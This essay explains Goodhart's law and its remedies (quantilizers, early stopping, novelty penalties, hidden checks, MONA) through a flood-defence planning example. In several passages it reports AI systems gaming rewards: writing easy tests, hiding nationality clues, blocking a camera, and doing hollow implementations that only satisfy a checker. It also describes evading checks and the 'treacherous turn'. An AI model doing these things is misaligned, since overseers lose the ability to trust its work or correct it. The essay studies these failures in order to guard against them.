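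Taking the best of n plans has a similar limit. A plan can win only if it is among the n draws, so its chance of winning is at most n·p(a). The best of 1,000 therefore has the same cap on harm as q = 0.1%, with a slightly lower expected quality of 2.2. Unlike the best-of-n cap, which grows with n, the quantilizer's cap stays at 1,000 however many plans the generator writes. From a million plans, the city would draw one of the top 1,000, about ten of which would be exploits.

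Rank-spreading in drug screening relies on similar reasoning. A softer variant picks at random from all the candidates but gives those with higher scores a better chance. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this variant on models that control robots, with 75 candidates for each choice. Across 60 cases, no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error, so the method offered only modest protection. Unlike a quantilizer, it can give most of the probability to one plan if its score is high enough.

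### When the base distribution is unsafe or too ordinary

The bound compares the quantilizer only with its base distribution. If exploits made up one plan in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000, they would fill the whole top 0.1%, and the quantilizer would choose an exploit almost every time.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers possible sources of a trusted distribution. One option is to train a model on human writing and ask it how a good person would carry out the task. The model might instead imitate someone who only believes they are good. Asking how an exceptionally capable person would do it could produce better plans, but also plans for powerful technologies with harmful side effects. A very selective search might reach text in which the model plays a deceptive AI pretending to be a human expert.

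The cap on the chance of choosing a bad plan applies to good plans too. Suppose the generator writes an adequate scheme for the coast once in a billion plans. A quantilizer with q = 0.1% then has at most a one-in-a-million chance of choosing one. Raising that chance to 10% would require a q of one in 100 million or less, and at that level the top fraction in the worked model contains no safe margin.

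*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, because it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. Drawing the best of 1,000 samples also takes 1,000 times as much computation as drawing one. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of planner, not to make generative models safer, and that they suit cases where the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The flood panel's ordinary embankments fit that description better than a barrier for the whole coast.

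MIRI mentions two further weaknesses in its announcement. One is that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. The expected harm under the base distribution is then already high, though offset by expected benefits, and the bound allows the harm to grow without guaranteeing that the benefits will be preserved.

Quantilizers also do badly when choices are repeated. Suppose the city awards ten separate contracts for pumping stations, and one bid in ten for each contract uses the cheap shared substation. If these bids score highest, a quantilizer with q = 10% picks one every time. Each choice stays within the tenfold cap, but the chance that all ten stations depend on the same substation rises from one in ten billion to certainty. To keep the cap on the combined result, the city would have to quantilize over complete sets of ten contracts.

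A quantilizer might also hand its task to a planner without such limits. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it builds new agents. MIRI answers that the base distribution can make such delegation improbable. But by the same bound, if one in 1,000 plans in the base distribution involves handing the work to an unrestricted optimiser, a quantilizer with q = 0.1% could do so every time.

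*Quantilization*, a reference page on a discussion forum, describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The city can still use the arithmetic to work out how rare exploits must be in the generator's output for a given amount of selection to be acceptable.

### Stopping before quality falls

Early stopping limits a search that improves a plan or a planner step by step. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derive a stopping rule and prove that, under certain assumptions, it prevents quality from falling later in the search.

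The agent in this study chooses actions in an environment with a finite number of states. Each possible behaviour is represented by a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state. Together, these points fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. Training moves the agent's point in the direction of the proxy reward, the imperfect measure it optimises.

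If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction raises both. But the point eventually reaches a face and can't go any further in that direction. It then slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true reward.

Suppose the path now makes an angle φ with the proxy, and the true reward could be up to θ away from the proxy. In the worst case the two angles add up, and the true reward starts to fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. The agent can't observe the true reward, but it can measure how much proxy reward it gains per unit moved, which is proportional to cos φ. Training should therefore stop when that gain falls below sin θ times the gain from moving straight along the proxy. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half the straight-line gain.

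Karwowski and colleagues tested this in grid worlds and other small artificial environments. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It loses this reward because it stops as soon as any reward function within θ of the proxy would begin to fall, even though almost all the others would still be rising.

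The guarantee holds only if θ is a true upper limit on how far the proxy is from the true reward. If the distance is greater than θ, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Overestimating θ only makes the rule stop too soon. The paper suggests estimating θ from the amount of training data, or from a more expensive measure of true reward such as expert judgement. The flood panel can't use the second method, because expert judgement is already its proxy.

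In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can find the breaking point of a general-purpose AI system in advance. Training uses limited data, models and computing power, so a trained model never fully satisfies its stated objective. The objective also omits part of what its developers want. Whether more optimisation helps or harms depends on the tail of the gap between the stated objective and the developers' real goal. The developers can't measure that tail because they can't express their real goal mathematically. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, either by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting model size.

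Their argument exposes the weak point in Karwowski and colleagues' guarantee, since a developer who doesn't know the gap can't be sure of θ either. But it is less convincing as a claim about every task. People can often recognise a good result without being able to define one mathematically, and Gui and colleagues used measured results to set a limit on search. They checked on one half of their data whether the four highest-scored of 32 answers were worse than average. If so, they set the limit at the number of candidates that gave the best results on that half, then tested it on the other half. The limit did about as well as a softer selection rule.

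Such a limit is valid only up to the number of candidates tested. Maier and colleagues' own proposal also has a problem, because nobody can tell whether a particular stopping point leaves a margin before the breaking point without knowing where the breaking point is. The city could more easily defend a limit at the search strength it has already used on plans that worked, although 500 ordinary projects would provide little evidence about that limit.

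### Measuring how unfamiliar a plan is

To refuse a plan outside its calibrated range, a panel needs some way to recognise one. The simplest is to compare the plan's visible features with those of plans it has judged. A panel that has never judged a barrier longer than five kilometres can refuse to score one of 40 kilometres. It could also compare a plan's predicted side effects with those that usually accompanied success, such as stable groundwater and normal river levels.

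Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure novelty by prediction error in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a small network to predict the features that a reward model computes internally when it scores a language model's typical answers. The network predicts well for answers like those it was trained on and badly for others. They then subtract a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score. Earlier researchers used similar errors for the opposite purpose of rewarding AI agents for exploring unfamiliar situations.

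On school-level mathematics problems, choosing by the reward model alone gave a peak accuracy of 79.3%, which fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the novelty penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 candidates. The penalty helped less when the small network learned to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, with a best accuracy of about 75% at 512 candidates.

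The penalty also helped on two other sets of problems, although Yu and colleagues had trained the network only on the school-level problems. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, accuracy with 512 candidates was 1.7% using the reward model alone, 11.0% with the penalty and 22.1% when they ignored the reward model and chose the most typical answer, so using the reward model lowered accuracy on those tasks. This is good evidence for avoiding strange answers when a scorer is weak, but weaker evidence for doing so when the goal is to find a solution that nobody has tried.

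A familiar description can also hide an unfamiliar mechanism. The schemes that run every pump from one substation use standard pumps, cables and switches, and each pumping station looks like one the panel has approved before, but the way the stations depend on one another is new. These schemes would score as normal on a novelty measure based on length, cost and components. They might also score as normal on one based on a reward model's internal features, if the model had never learned to represent power supplies.

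The city could instead measure novelty on a map of what each part needs to work, but someone would have to think to include the power supply.

### Checks that the planner never saw

*Detect Goodhart and shut down* proposes checking plans much as machine learning researchers check a model, by testing it on data they left out of its training. People would describe the same goal in many overlapping ways, including its intended result, the means they expect and its later consequences. The planner would see only some of these descriptions. If its plan also satisfied the others, that would be evidence that the plan didn't exploit a gap in the goal.

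For a request to bring coffee, the hidden checks might be that the household's water use stays normal, there are no loud noises, and the same number of people remain in the house. The flood city could hide a requirement that no single fault stop more than two pumps. That check would catch the shared substation even if nobody writing the checks had thought of substations.

A risk acknowledged in the proposal is that people could keep revising the goal until a plan passed, which would turn the hidden checks into targets. A planner that knew about the checks would also try to get around them. Designers would therefore give the planner a conditional goal: carry out the task if its description is correct, and otherwise shut down. The planner would learn which condition held by working out what plan it would have made without any checks, then testing that plan. Designers could also make shutdown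 the more attractive outcome, so that a planner that rigged the test would rig it in favour of shutting down.

One commenter objected that a clever, unexpected solution and an exploited loophole have the same structure, and that people tell them apart only by whether they like the result. Blocking loopholes would then also block clever solutions. The post's author replied that a loophole exploits a difference between the stated goal and the real one, so checks that test only for things people really want should not block good solutions. The commenter agreed that such redundant checks were sound engineering, and compared them to the independent team that tested the Space Shuttle's software. But checks that test only for what people expect a solution to look like would still exclude good solutions that people did not expect.

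Another commenter questioned whether the conditional goal was coherent, since a planner that prefers one of its possible plans to shutting down has a reason to help that plan pass. The author compared the planner to a patient who hopes for a negative medical test but doesn't tamper with it, because the patient needs the true result to decide what to do next. The commenter answered that a true result is useful to the planner only if the planner already wants what people want.

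They did not resolve this disagreement. The proposal also assumes that designers can keep the planner from learning about the checks while it makes the plan that will be tested, and that they can write the condition into its model of the world. Hidden checks on an ordinary planner's output need neither assumption, as long as the planner doesn't learn from the rejections.

### Small trials before large commitments

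A refusal does not have to be permanent. The city can extend the calibrated range by building something slightly beyond it, measuring the result, and letting the panel learn from any difference between its judgment and that result.

The further trials go beyond past experience, the fewer the city needs to detect the panel's bias. In the earlier example, the panel overrates a barrier of L kilometres by 0.02L² points, and its ordinary errors are about 7 points. For the average overestimate to be twice its standard error, the city would need about 800 barriers of five kilometres, 50 of ten kilometres or three of 20 kilometres. Trials close to past experience are the safest, but each reveals very little, so a cautious programme can be slow.

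Some changes are easier to try because the city can undo them. For example, engineers could close the bay with temporary gates for a single tide, see how quickly river water rose behind them, and then reopen the gates.

A short trial is unlikely to include a severe storm, and it will miss slow effects such as sediment filling a channel, which may take decades. Once people have built homes behind a barrier, opening the gates no longer restores the earlier situation. Some effects also appear only at full scale, such as a failure that occurs only when dozens of gates share one control system. Where a trial can't test an effect, the city must rely on models and judgement, or do without the scheme.

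### Approving each step in advance

Plans can also go wrong through a sequence of steps that each look reasonable. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, because an early step earns credit for any reward it leads to later, even if no overseer understands why it helped. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a training method that removes this credit for later rewards. The agent learns to maximise only the immediate reward for each step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be in the future. The overseer can look far ahead, but the agent gains nothing from later consequences that the overseer did not foresee.

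The MONA paper tested its training method in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the reward for writing tests came only from the overseer's approval, so the model had no incentive to make them easy.

In the second setting, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loans. The reward favoured decisions that matched a biased record. Ordinary training taught the model to hide clues about nationality in the summary and use them when deciding, and MONA prevented this. In the third setting, a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more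 boxes.

The agents trained with MONA gave up the extra reward that these exploits brought, as intended. But they also can't learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer doesn't recognise the value of its early steps, so their performance depends heavily on the overseer's foresight. The experiments used two-step tasks and a small grid world, which provide little evidence of how much performance MONA would sacrifice in long engineering projects.

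MONA also doesn't stop an exploit that fits into a single step. If the panel misses the substation and so approves a pumping layout, training will still reward that layout. And if overseers revise their approvals after seeing which early steps led to high rewards, some of the long-range feedback returns.

### Good plans that caution rejects

How much is lost by refusing unfamiliar plans depends on how much of their high scores reflects real merit. Suppose a planner writes 10,000 schemes, and 1% of them are unusual. As in the earlier flood example, scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 10 for ordinary schemes and 20 for unusual ones. The best ordinary scheme will score about 88 on average, and the best unusual one about 100.

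If half the variance in each group's scores is real merit, the ordinary scheme's expected quality is about 69 and the unusual scheme's is about 75, so the city loses 6 points by refusing the unusual one. If only a tenth of the variance among unusual schemes is real merit, the unusual scheme's expected quality is 55, and the city gains 14 points by refusing it. The two schemes have equal expected quality when real merit makes up about 38% of the variance among unusual schemes. The city can't tell from records of ordinary projects which case it is in.

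Experts can doubt a choice that turns out to be very good. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first suspected a mistake. The program estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a human player would choose it. AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to admire the move.

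A quantilizer that used human moves as its base distribution and q = 1% would have played it at most 1% of the time, and a panel that refused unfamiliar moves would never have allowed it.

AlphaGo had evidence that a flood planner lacks. The rules of Go are fully known, and the program had learned from a huge number of complete games with clear winners. Also, the move is famous because it worked. In the fourth game, after a surprising move by Lee, AlphaGo made several moves that commentators also thought were bad. This time the commentators were right, and AlphaGo lost the game.

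## Telling the four mechanisms apart

Limiting search and refusing unfamiliar plans help mainly against extremal failures. If approved plans disappoint for another reason, these measures will restrict the city's choices without helping much. The studies of docking, reward models, research proposals and human raters each support some explanations and leave others open.

| | Docking screens | Reward models | Research proposals | Human raters |
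|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Ranking of up to 1.6 billion molecules | Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning | Claude's choice of 49 ideas from about 1,400 | Reinforcement learning on a language model |
| Judge | Docking score | Small reward model | Claude, then human experts | Imitations of human judgement during training, then human raters |
| Earlier checks on the judge | Known ligands and decoys | Held-out pairs of ordinary answers | Accepted and rejected conference papers, for Claude only | Raters' accuracy on outputs from before the training |
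| Measure of outcome | Laboratory tests and inspection of molecules | Score from a larger reward model | Other experts' scores for the finished projects | Reference answers and full sets of program tests |
| Best-supported mechanism | Extremal at the very top, regressional further down | Something beyond simple regression, probably extremal | Regressional, for part of the fall | Causal, for the questions |
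| Left unresolved | Whether a particular failed molecule was an artifact or an ordinary false hit | Extremal failure or errors that depend on quality | Selection, wording or unfamiliarity | Better appearance or unfamiliar code, for the programs |

None of these studies provides evidence of adversarial Goodhart. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for it, and the results with human raters can be explained without a model that intends to mislead anyone. The clearest causal evidence comes from the freelance coding jobs, where AI tools produced well-tailored proposals without the effort that tailoring used to indicate.

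A city with a set of finished plans can run four tests, starting with the cheapest, which is to check whether the contractors built what the panel approved. Li and Chen describe the same order of elimination in the execution study, which ruled out changes by the people doing the work and changes in the evaluation method before attributing the problem to the ideas and their judges.

### Shortfall beyond ordinary regression

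We should expect approved plans to turn out worse than their scores, so a shortfall alone means little. In the worked model, ordinary plans that score at least 6 average about 6.3 in score and 3.15 in quality. When the exploits are included, the average quality of plans approved at that threshold is about −0.7.

The city doesn't know which plans are exploits, so it would forecast each plan's quality as half its score. Those forecasts average about 3.6, because the exploits score 8. The excess shortfall is therefore about 4.3 points.

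A few finished plans are enough to notice this, provided at least one is an exploit. An ordinary plan's quality is typically within about 0.7 points of its forecast, while an exploit's is 9 points below. Ten plans approved at a threshold of 6 almost always include at least one exploit, but the chance falls to about 38% at a threshold of 5 and only about 4% at a threshold of 4.

The forecast assumes normally distributed errors, but heavy-tailed errors that are independent of a plan's quality could also produce a large excess. Independent errors can't, however, make disasters more common among approved plans than among unselected ones. Suppose the city has finished 500 randomly chosen plans without a disaster, which makes a disaster rate above 0.6% unlikely. Even at that rate, if errors were independent of quality, the chance of two or more disasters among ten approved plans would be less than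 one in 600. Two disasters would therefore be strong evidence that the panel's errors depend on quality, but not that the failure is extremal, because bad plans might simply be harder to judge.

The correlation among approved plans is a poor substitute for this comparison because it falls even when selection works well. It can even be higher in the worse case, as Majka and El-Mhamdi's formulas for jointly normal quality and error show. Suppose quality has variance 1 and error has variance 0.5. At a high threshold, the expected quality of approved plans is about 0.78 times the threshold if the covariance is −0.3, but only 0.62 times if it is +0.3. Yet the correlation among approved plans is nearly three times as high with the positive covariance.

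A second panel can't replace measured results either. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests choosing by one measure and forecasting with another whose errors are independent. That works for ordinary plans, but if the second panel also overlooks shared substations, it will score the exploits at 8 too, and its scores for the approved plans will average about 5.5 instead of the expected 3.6. Such close agreement could mean a shared blind spot or a batch of outstanding plans.

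### Excess among unusual plans

If the shortfall is too large, the city can check whether it occurs mainly in unusual plans. Demski and Garrabrant relate the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation (predicting within the range of past data) and extrapolation (predicting beyond it). A panel can use its records to judge how far to discount a high score on an ordinary embankment, but those records may not help it choose the discount for a 40-kilometre barrier.

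The city should decide which plans count as unusual before it sees the results, and compare plans with similar scores. That comparison can be hard among the highest-scoring plans, because few of them may be ordinary. In the first flood example, where one candidate in 100 was unusual, only two or three of 20 finished plans that had scored above 90 would be ordinary.

A large shortfall among unusual plans has at least two possible explanations. Suppose ordinary plans that score 100 have an average quality of 75, but unusual plans with that score average only 55. The panel may be biased, giving unusual plans the same average score as ordinary plans, 50, when their average quality is only 30. If half of a plan's 50-point lead over the average score reflects real quality, as it does for ordinary plans, its expected quality is 30 + 25 = 55. Or the panel may be unbiased but much less precise about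 unusual plans. Their average quality would then be 50, and if only a tenth of the lead reflects real quality, the expected quality is 50 + 5 = 55. The difference would show among unusual plans that score 50, whose quality would average 30 if the panel is biased and 50 if it is only imprecise. To find out, the city needs results from unusual plans with mediocre scores, which it has little reason to build.

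Grouping molecules by charge was useful in the AmpC docking screen because the chemists already knew that charge mattered. Mailhot and colleagues report artifacts there among the few top molecules that lacked a negative charge. Nobody on the flood panel knows that power supplies matter, so the panel would treat the substation schemes as ordinary, and the excess would show up among familiar-looking plans.

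The city could then examine the failures for a common feature. If it checks enough features, it will find one that a handful of failures share by chance, so it should test any feature it finds on plans not used in the search.

### Sampled plans and altered plans

*Goodhart Taxonomy* says that causal Goodhart disappears when someone samples a case with a high score instead of acting to raise the score. The city can therefore compare plans that scored well as first drafts with plans that a planner revised until they scored well.

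Suppose drafts score 50 on average and half the variance in their scores reflects real merit. Drafts that score 70 then have an average quality of 60. Now suppose the planner revises drafts that scored 50 until they also score 70. If it only polished the appendices, their average quality is still 50, and the problem shows up as a 10-point gap below unrevised drafts with the same score. If it improved the designs by the full 20 points, their average quality is 70, which is higher than that of the unrevised drafts because none of the 20-point gain came from luck.

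If half the gain in score is real, the revised plans average 60 in quality, the same as the others. Comparing plans with equal scores would then reveal no problem, even though half the gain was only in appearance. The city can avoid this mistake by choosing at random which drafts the planner revises, building some plans from each group, and comparing the rise in quality with the rise in score. Here, quality would rise by 10 points and score by 20. Random choice also prevents the planner from revising only its weakest drafts.

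Old records can't replace this experiment, because they show how scores and quality were related when nobody was optimizing for the score. Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* shows the same difficulty in a simple example with standard learning algorithms. An off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen by a different decision rule, treated a correlation as a cause, but an on-policy algorithm, which learns from the results of its own current behaviour, did not.

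The panel can misunderstand causes and still pass this test. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the same misunderstanding produces regressional or extremal errors when the regulator only selects. A panel that credits long appendices will overrate some careless teams that happened to write them, even if nobody adds pages to win points.

Training a language model doesn't fit clearly on either side of the comparison. Best-of-n selection samples answers, while reinforcement learning changes how the model produces them. Gao and colleagues found that, at equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning had a lower gold score than best-of-n early on but later reached a higher peak. This gives no clear sign that training causes additional damage, but the evidence is weak because the two methods may favour different answers for other reasons.

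### What the planner knows and what it gains

The city can test for adversarial Goodhart by showing the panel's past verdicts to only some planners, and by paying some planners a flat fee and others a bonus for each approval.

As an invented example, suppose the excess shortfall is about 2 points for planners on a flat fee, with or without the verdicts, while for planners on a bonus it is 3 points without the verdicts and 12 with them. That would suggest the bonus gives planners a reason to look for blind spots and the verdicts help them do it. If the excess were the same in all four groups, a more likely explanation would be that the ordinary supply of plans already contains exploits.

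Changing the payment separates two cases that Manheim and Garrabrant both class as adversarial. In a cobra effect, the city's own incentive creates the problem, so removing the bonus should help. The property developer who wants building land will keep submitting the same schemes even for a flat fee. To detect this goal, the city could ask for the developer's unsubmitted drafts. If the submitted schemes open far more land than drafts with equally high scores, the developer is probably selecting for land. But the developer could hide those drafts or never write them.

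Even without the verdicts, a planner may know a lot about reviewers, for instance from published decisions or its training data. Knowledge can also raise the shortfall without any scheming, since a planner that trains on verdicts will produce more of whatever the panel overrates. The most serious gap is that a planner which recognises the test would look harmless in all four groups. Garrabrant describes an AI system's "treacherous turn" as adversarial Goodhart: the system does what people want while it is too weak to take over, and people use that good behaviour to predict what it will do later.

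### When mechanisms combine

An adversary can work through any of the other mechanisms. Garrabrant notes that it can manipulate a few cases with extreme scores more easily than all cases. For example, the developer could submit only schemes that close the bay, where the panel's scores are 40 points too high. The city would find the excess shortfall among unusual plans and might conclude that it has an extremal problem. That conclusion would be correct but incomplete, because if the panel learned to judge closed bays, the developer would look for another kind of scheme that the panel overrates.

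Dismissing the developer wouldn't improve the panel's judgment of closed bays. An honest planner that searched hard enough would eventually propose one, and the panel would overrate it just as much.

Remedies can also work against each other. Quantilization limits extremal failures but gives little protection when an adversary wrote the proposals. Keeping the scoring rule secret may stop an ordinary supplier from gaming it, though Garrabrant doubts this would work against a superintelligent one. Secrecy does nothing about lucky errors or about blind spots that a search reaches by chance.

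Garrabrant's one other idea for defeating adversaries is to choose a very simple measure and optimise it extremely hard. This requires more search, whereas quantilization requires less. Suppose people want to travel to Mars and ask for the fastest route. A plan with a hidden extra purpose would probably take longer, so it would lose to a plan without one. But the fastest route may involve acceleration that no passenger could survive, which is an extremal failure. Garrabrant stresses that this approach is the best he has, but that it isn't a good one.

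### Objections to the categories

Some critics think "adversarial" covers too much. A supplier that falsifies a soil survey and one that splits a project in two to stay under a cost limit both exploit the city's scoring, but an audit would deal with the false survey, while the split project calls for a scoring rule without a sharp cut-off. A related complaint is that the other categories describe a statistical relation, whereas this one describes the agents involved.

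This complaint is fair, but the adversarial category is still useful if it identifies who is exploiting a failure, while the regressional, extremal and causal categories describe how a score stops indicating quality. The developer's closed bay is then both extremal and adversarial, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe such cases the same way.

Even people who like the taxonomy can find it hard to apply. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* considers someone who notices that others agree with them more as they gain power. If the others are deliberately flattering this person, the case seems adversarial. If the person simply acts more important and wins more arguments, the post treats the case as closer to regressional. By the test of sampling and altering, this second case looks causal, because the person increases agreement without improving the arguments.

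Another objection is that regressional Goodhart isn't what Goodhart meant. He described a regularity that collapses, but among the worked model's ordinary plans, higher scores predict better plans equally well at every level. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories don't match what the original authors discussed, and Garrabrant considers adversarial Goodhart the main mechanism behind the original law.

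A narrower definition of Goodhart's law would count only failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure. The first diagnostic test already subtracts ordinary regression before looking for other effects. The city needs an estimate of that regression under either definition.

### Structure, function and randomness

A different classification starts from what the decision-maker misunderstood. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, presents a scheme that he credits to a colleague, Justin. It uses causal diagrams, in which arrows run from an intervention to the target it is supposed to improve, and from the target to a measurement. People can be wrong about three aspects of such a diagram:

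- structure, or which things affect which
- function, or how large an effect is and what shape it takes
- randomness, or how the chance elements vary

Missing the shared substation is an error of structure, because the panel's picture has no arrow from the power supply to the pumps. Crediting 2 points for every kilometre of barrier is an error of function. Assuming that storm damage has a thin tail when it has a fat one is an error of randomness.

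Mateusz also separates three reasons for the error. The diagram may have been wrong from the start, it may have gone out of date, or the decision-maker's own action may have disturbed something the diagram left out. Knowing the reason could help the city choose a remedy. Better study of past projects can correct a diagram that was always wrong, while updating an old one requires fresh data. To learn how closing the bay changes the tides, the city may need a trial closure.

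In this scheme, extremal Goodhart is a special case of an error of function, and causal Goodhart is an error of structure. Adversarial Goodhart is a case in which conditions have changed since the decision-maker learned the diagram. Mateusz places regressional Goodhart where an intervention affects the measurement directly as well as through the target, not under randomness, where one might expect it. This placement is a better fit for a planner that alters plans than for one that only picks the plan with the highest score, because picking a lucky plan doesn't cause its luck.

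Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, also classify failures by causal structure. They distinguish ordinary confounding, where a common factor influences both goal and measure, from "mirror confounding" and a cascading structure. They conclude that a system that learns without accounting for this structure can end up with a misaligned measure.

Mateusz intends the typology to be complete, but to classify a failure with it, the city must already know which part of the panel's picture was wrong. The typology also assumes that people finish learning by observation before they intervene, whereas a panel keeps learning from the projects it approves. One reader asked for examples with real data, such as language models that improve on an old benchmark but not on a newer one, and asked whether the typology would explain the difference. Mateusz lists finding more real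 cases as one of the next steps.

### One set of labels with different definitions

Researchers who use Garrabrant's four names don't always mean the same things by them. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) use the names in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* to discuss the kinds of cheating in their data. Separately, they trained a small neural network to recognise when AI agents had cheated on command-line tasks. The network learned from three facts about each attempt: whether it earned a reward, whether it was a cheat and whether the agent had been told to cheat. Its accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the four names.

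Belenky and colleagues call a failure regressional when the measure tracks the goal at first but the correlation weakens under pressure. Their example is a request for fast code. Speed goes with good engineering until an agent pushes so hard for it that nobody can maintain the code. Under the original definitions, this failure would be extremal, because the old relation between speed and quality no longer holds.

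Their "adversarial" covers any optimiser that actively exploits the gap between measure and goal, including an agent that reads the checking program to find the expected answers. They even describe a training signal as the adversary when it makes a model too agreeable. Garrabrant's version requires an agent with a different goal.

The same kind of cheating can also be classed under different mechanisms. Belenky and colleagues class "hollow implementation", in which an agent satisfies the checker without doing the real work, as extremal. It accounts for 2,243 of the recorded attempts. Manheim and Garrabrant would probably class many of these as cobra effects, since the reward gives the agent a reason to act on the measure directly. A count of failures by mechanism could therefore change a great deal depending on whose definitions are used.

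Gao and colleagues had earlier broadened "causal" in a similar way. They treat causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart that can arise when someone selects longer answers. By Garrabrant's test, however, selection alone can't produce it.

The two definitions of "extremal" give different answers for the flood barrier. Manheim and Garrabrant call a failure extremal when a known relation fails, and Belenky and colleagues when optimisation passes a threshold beyond which more of it makes the outcome worse. At 40 kilometres, the panel's rule already credits the barrier with far too much benefit, so the failure is extremal by the first definition. But each added kilometre still does some good until the barrier reaches 50 kilometres, so the failure is extremal by the second definition only beyond that length.
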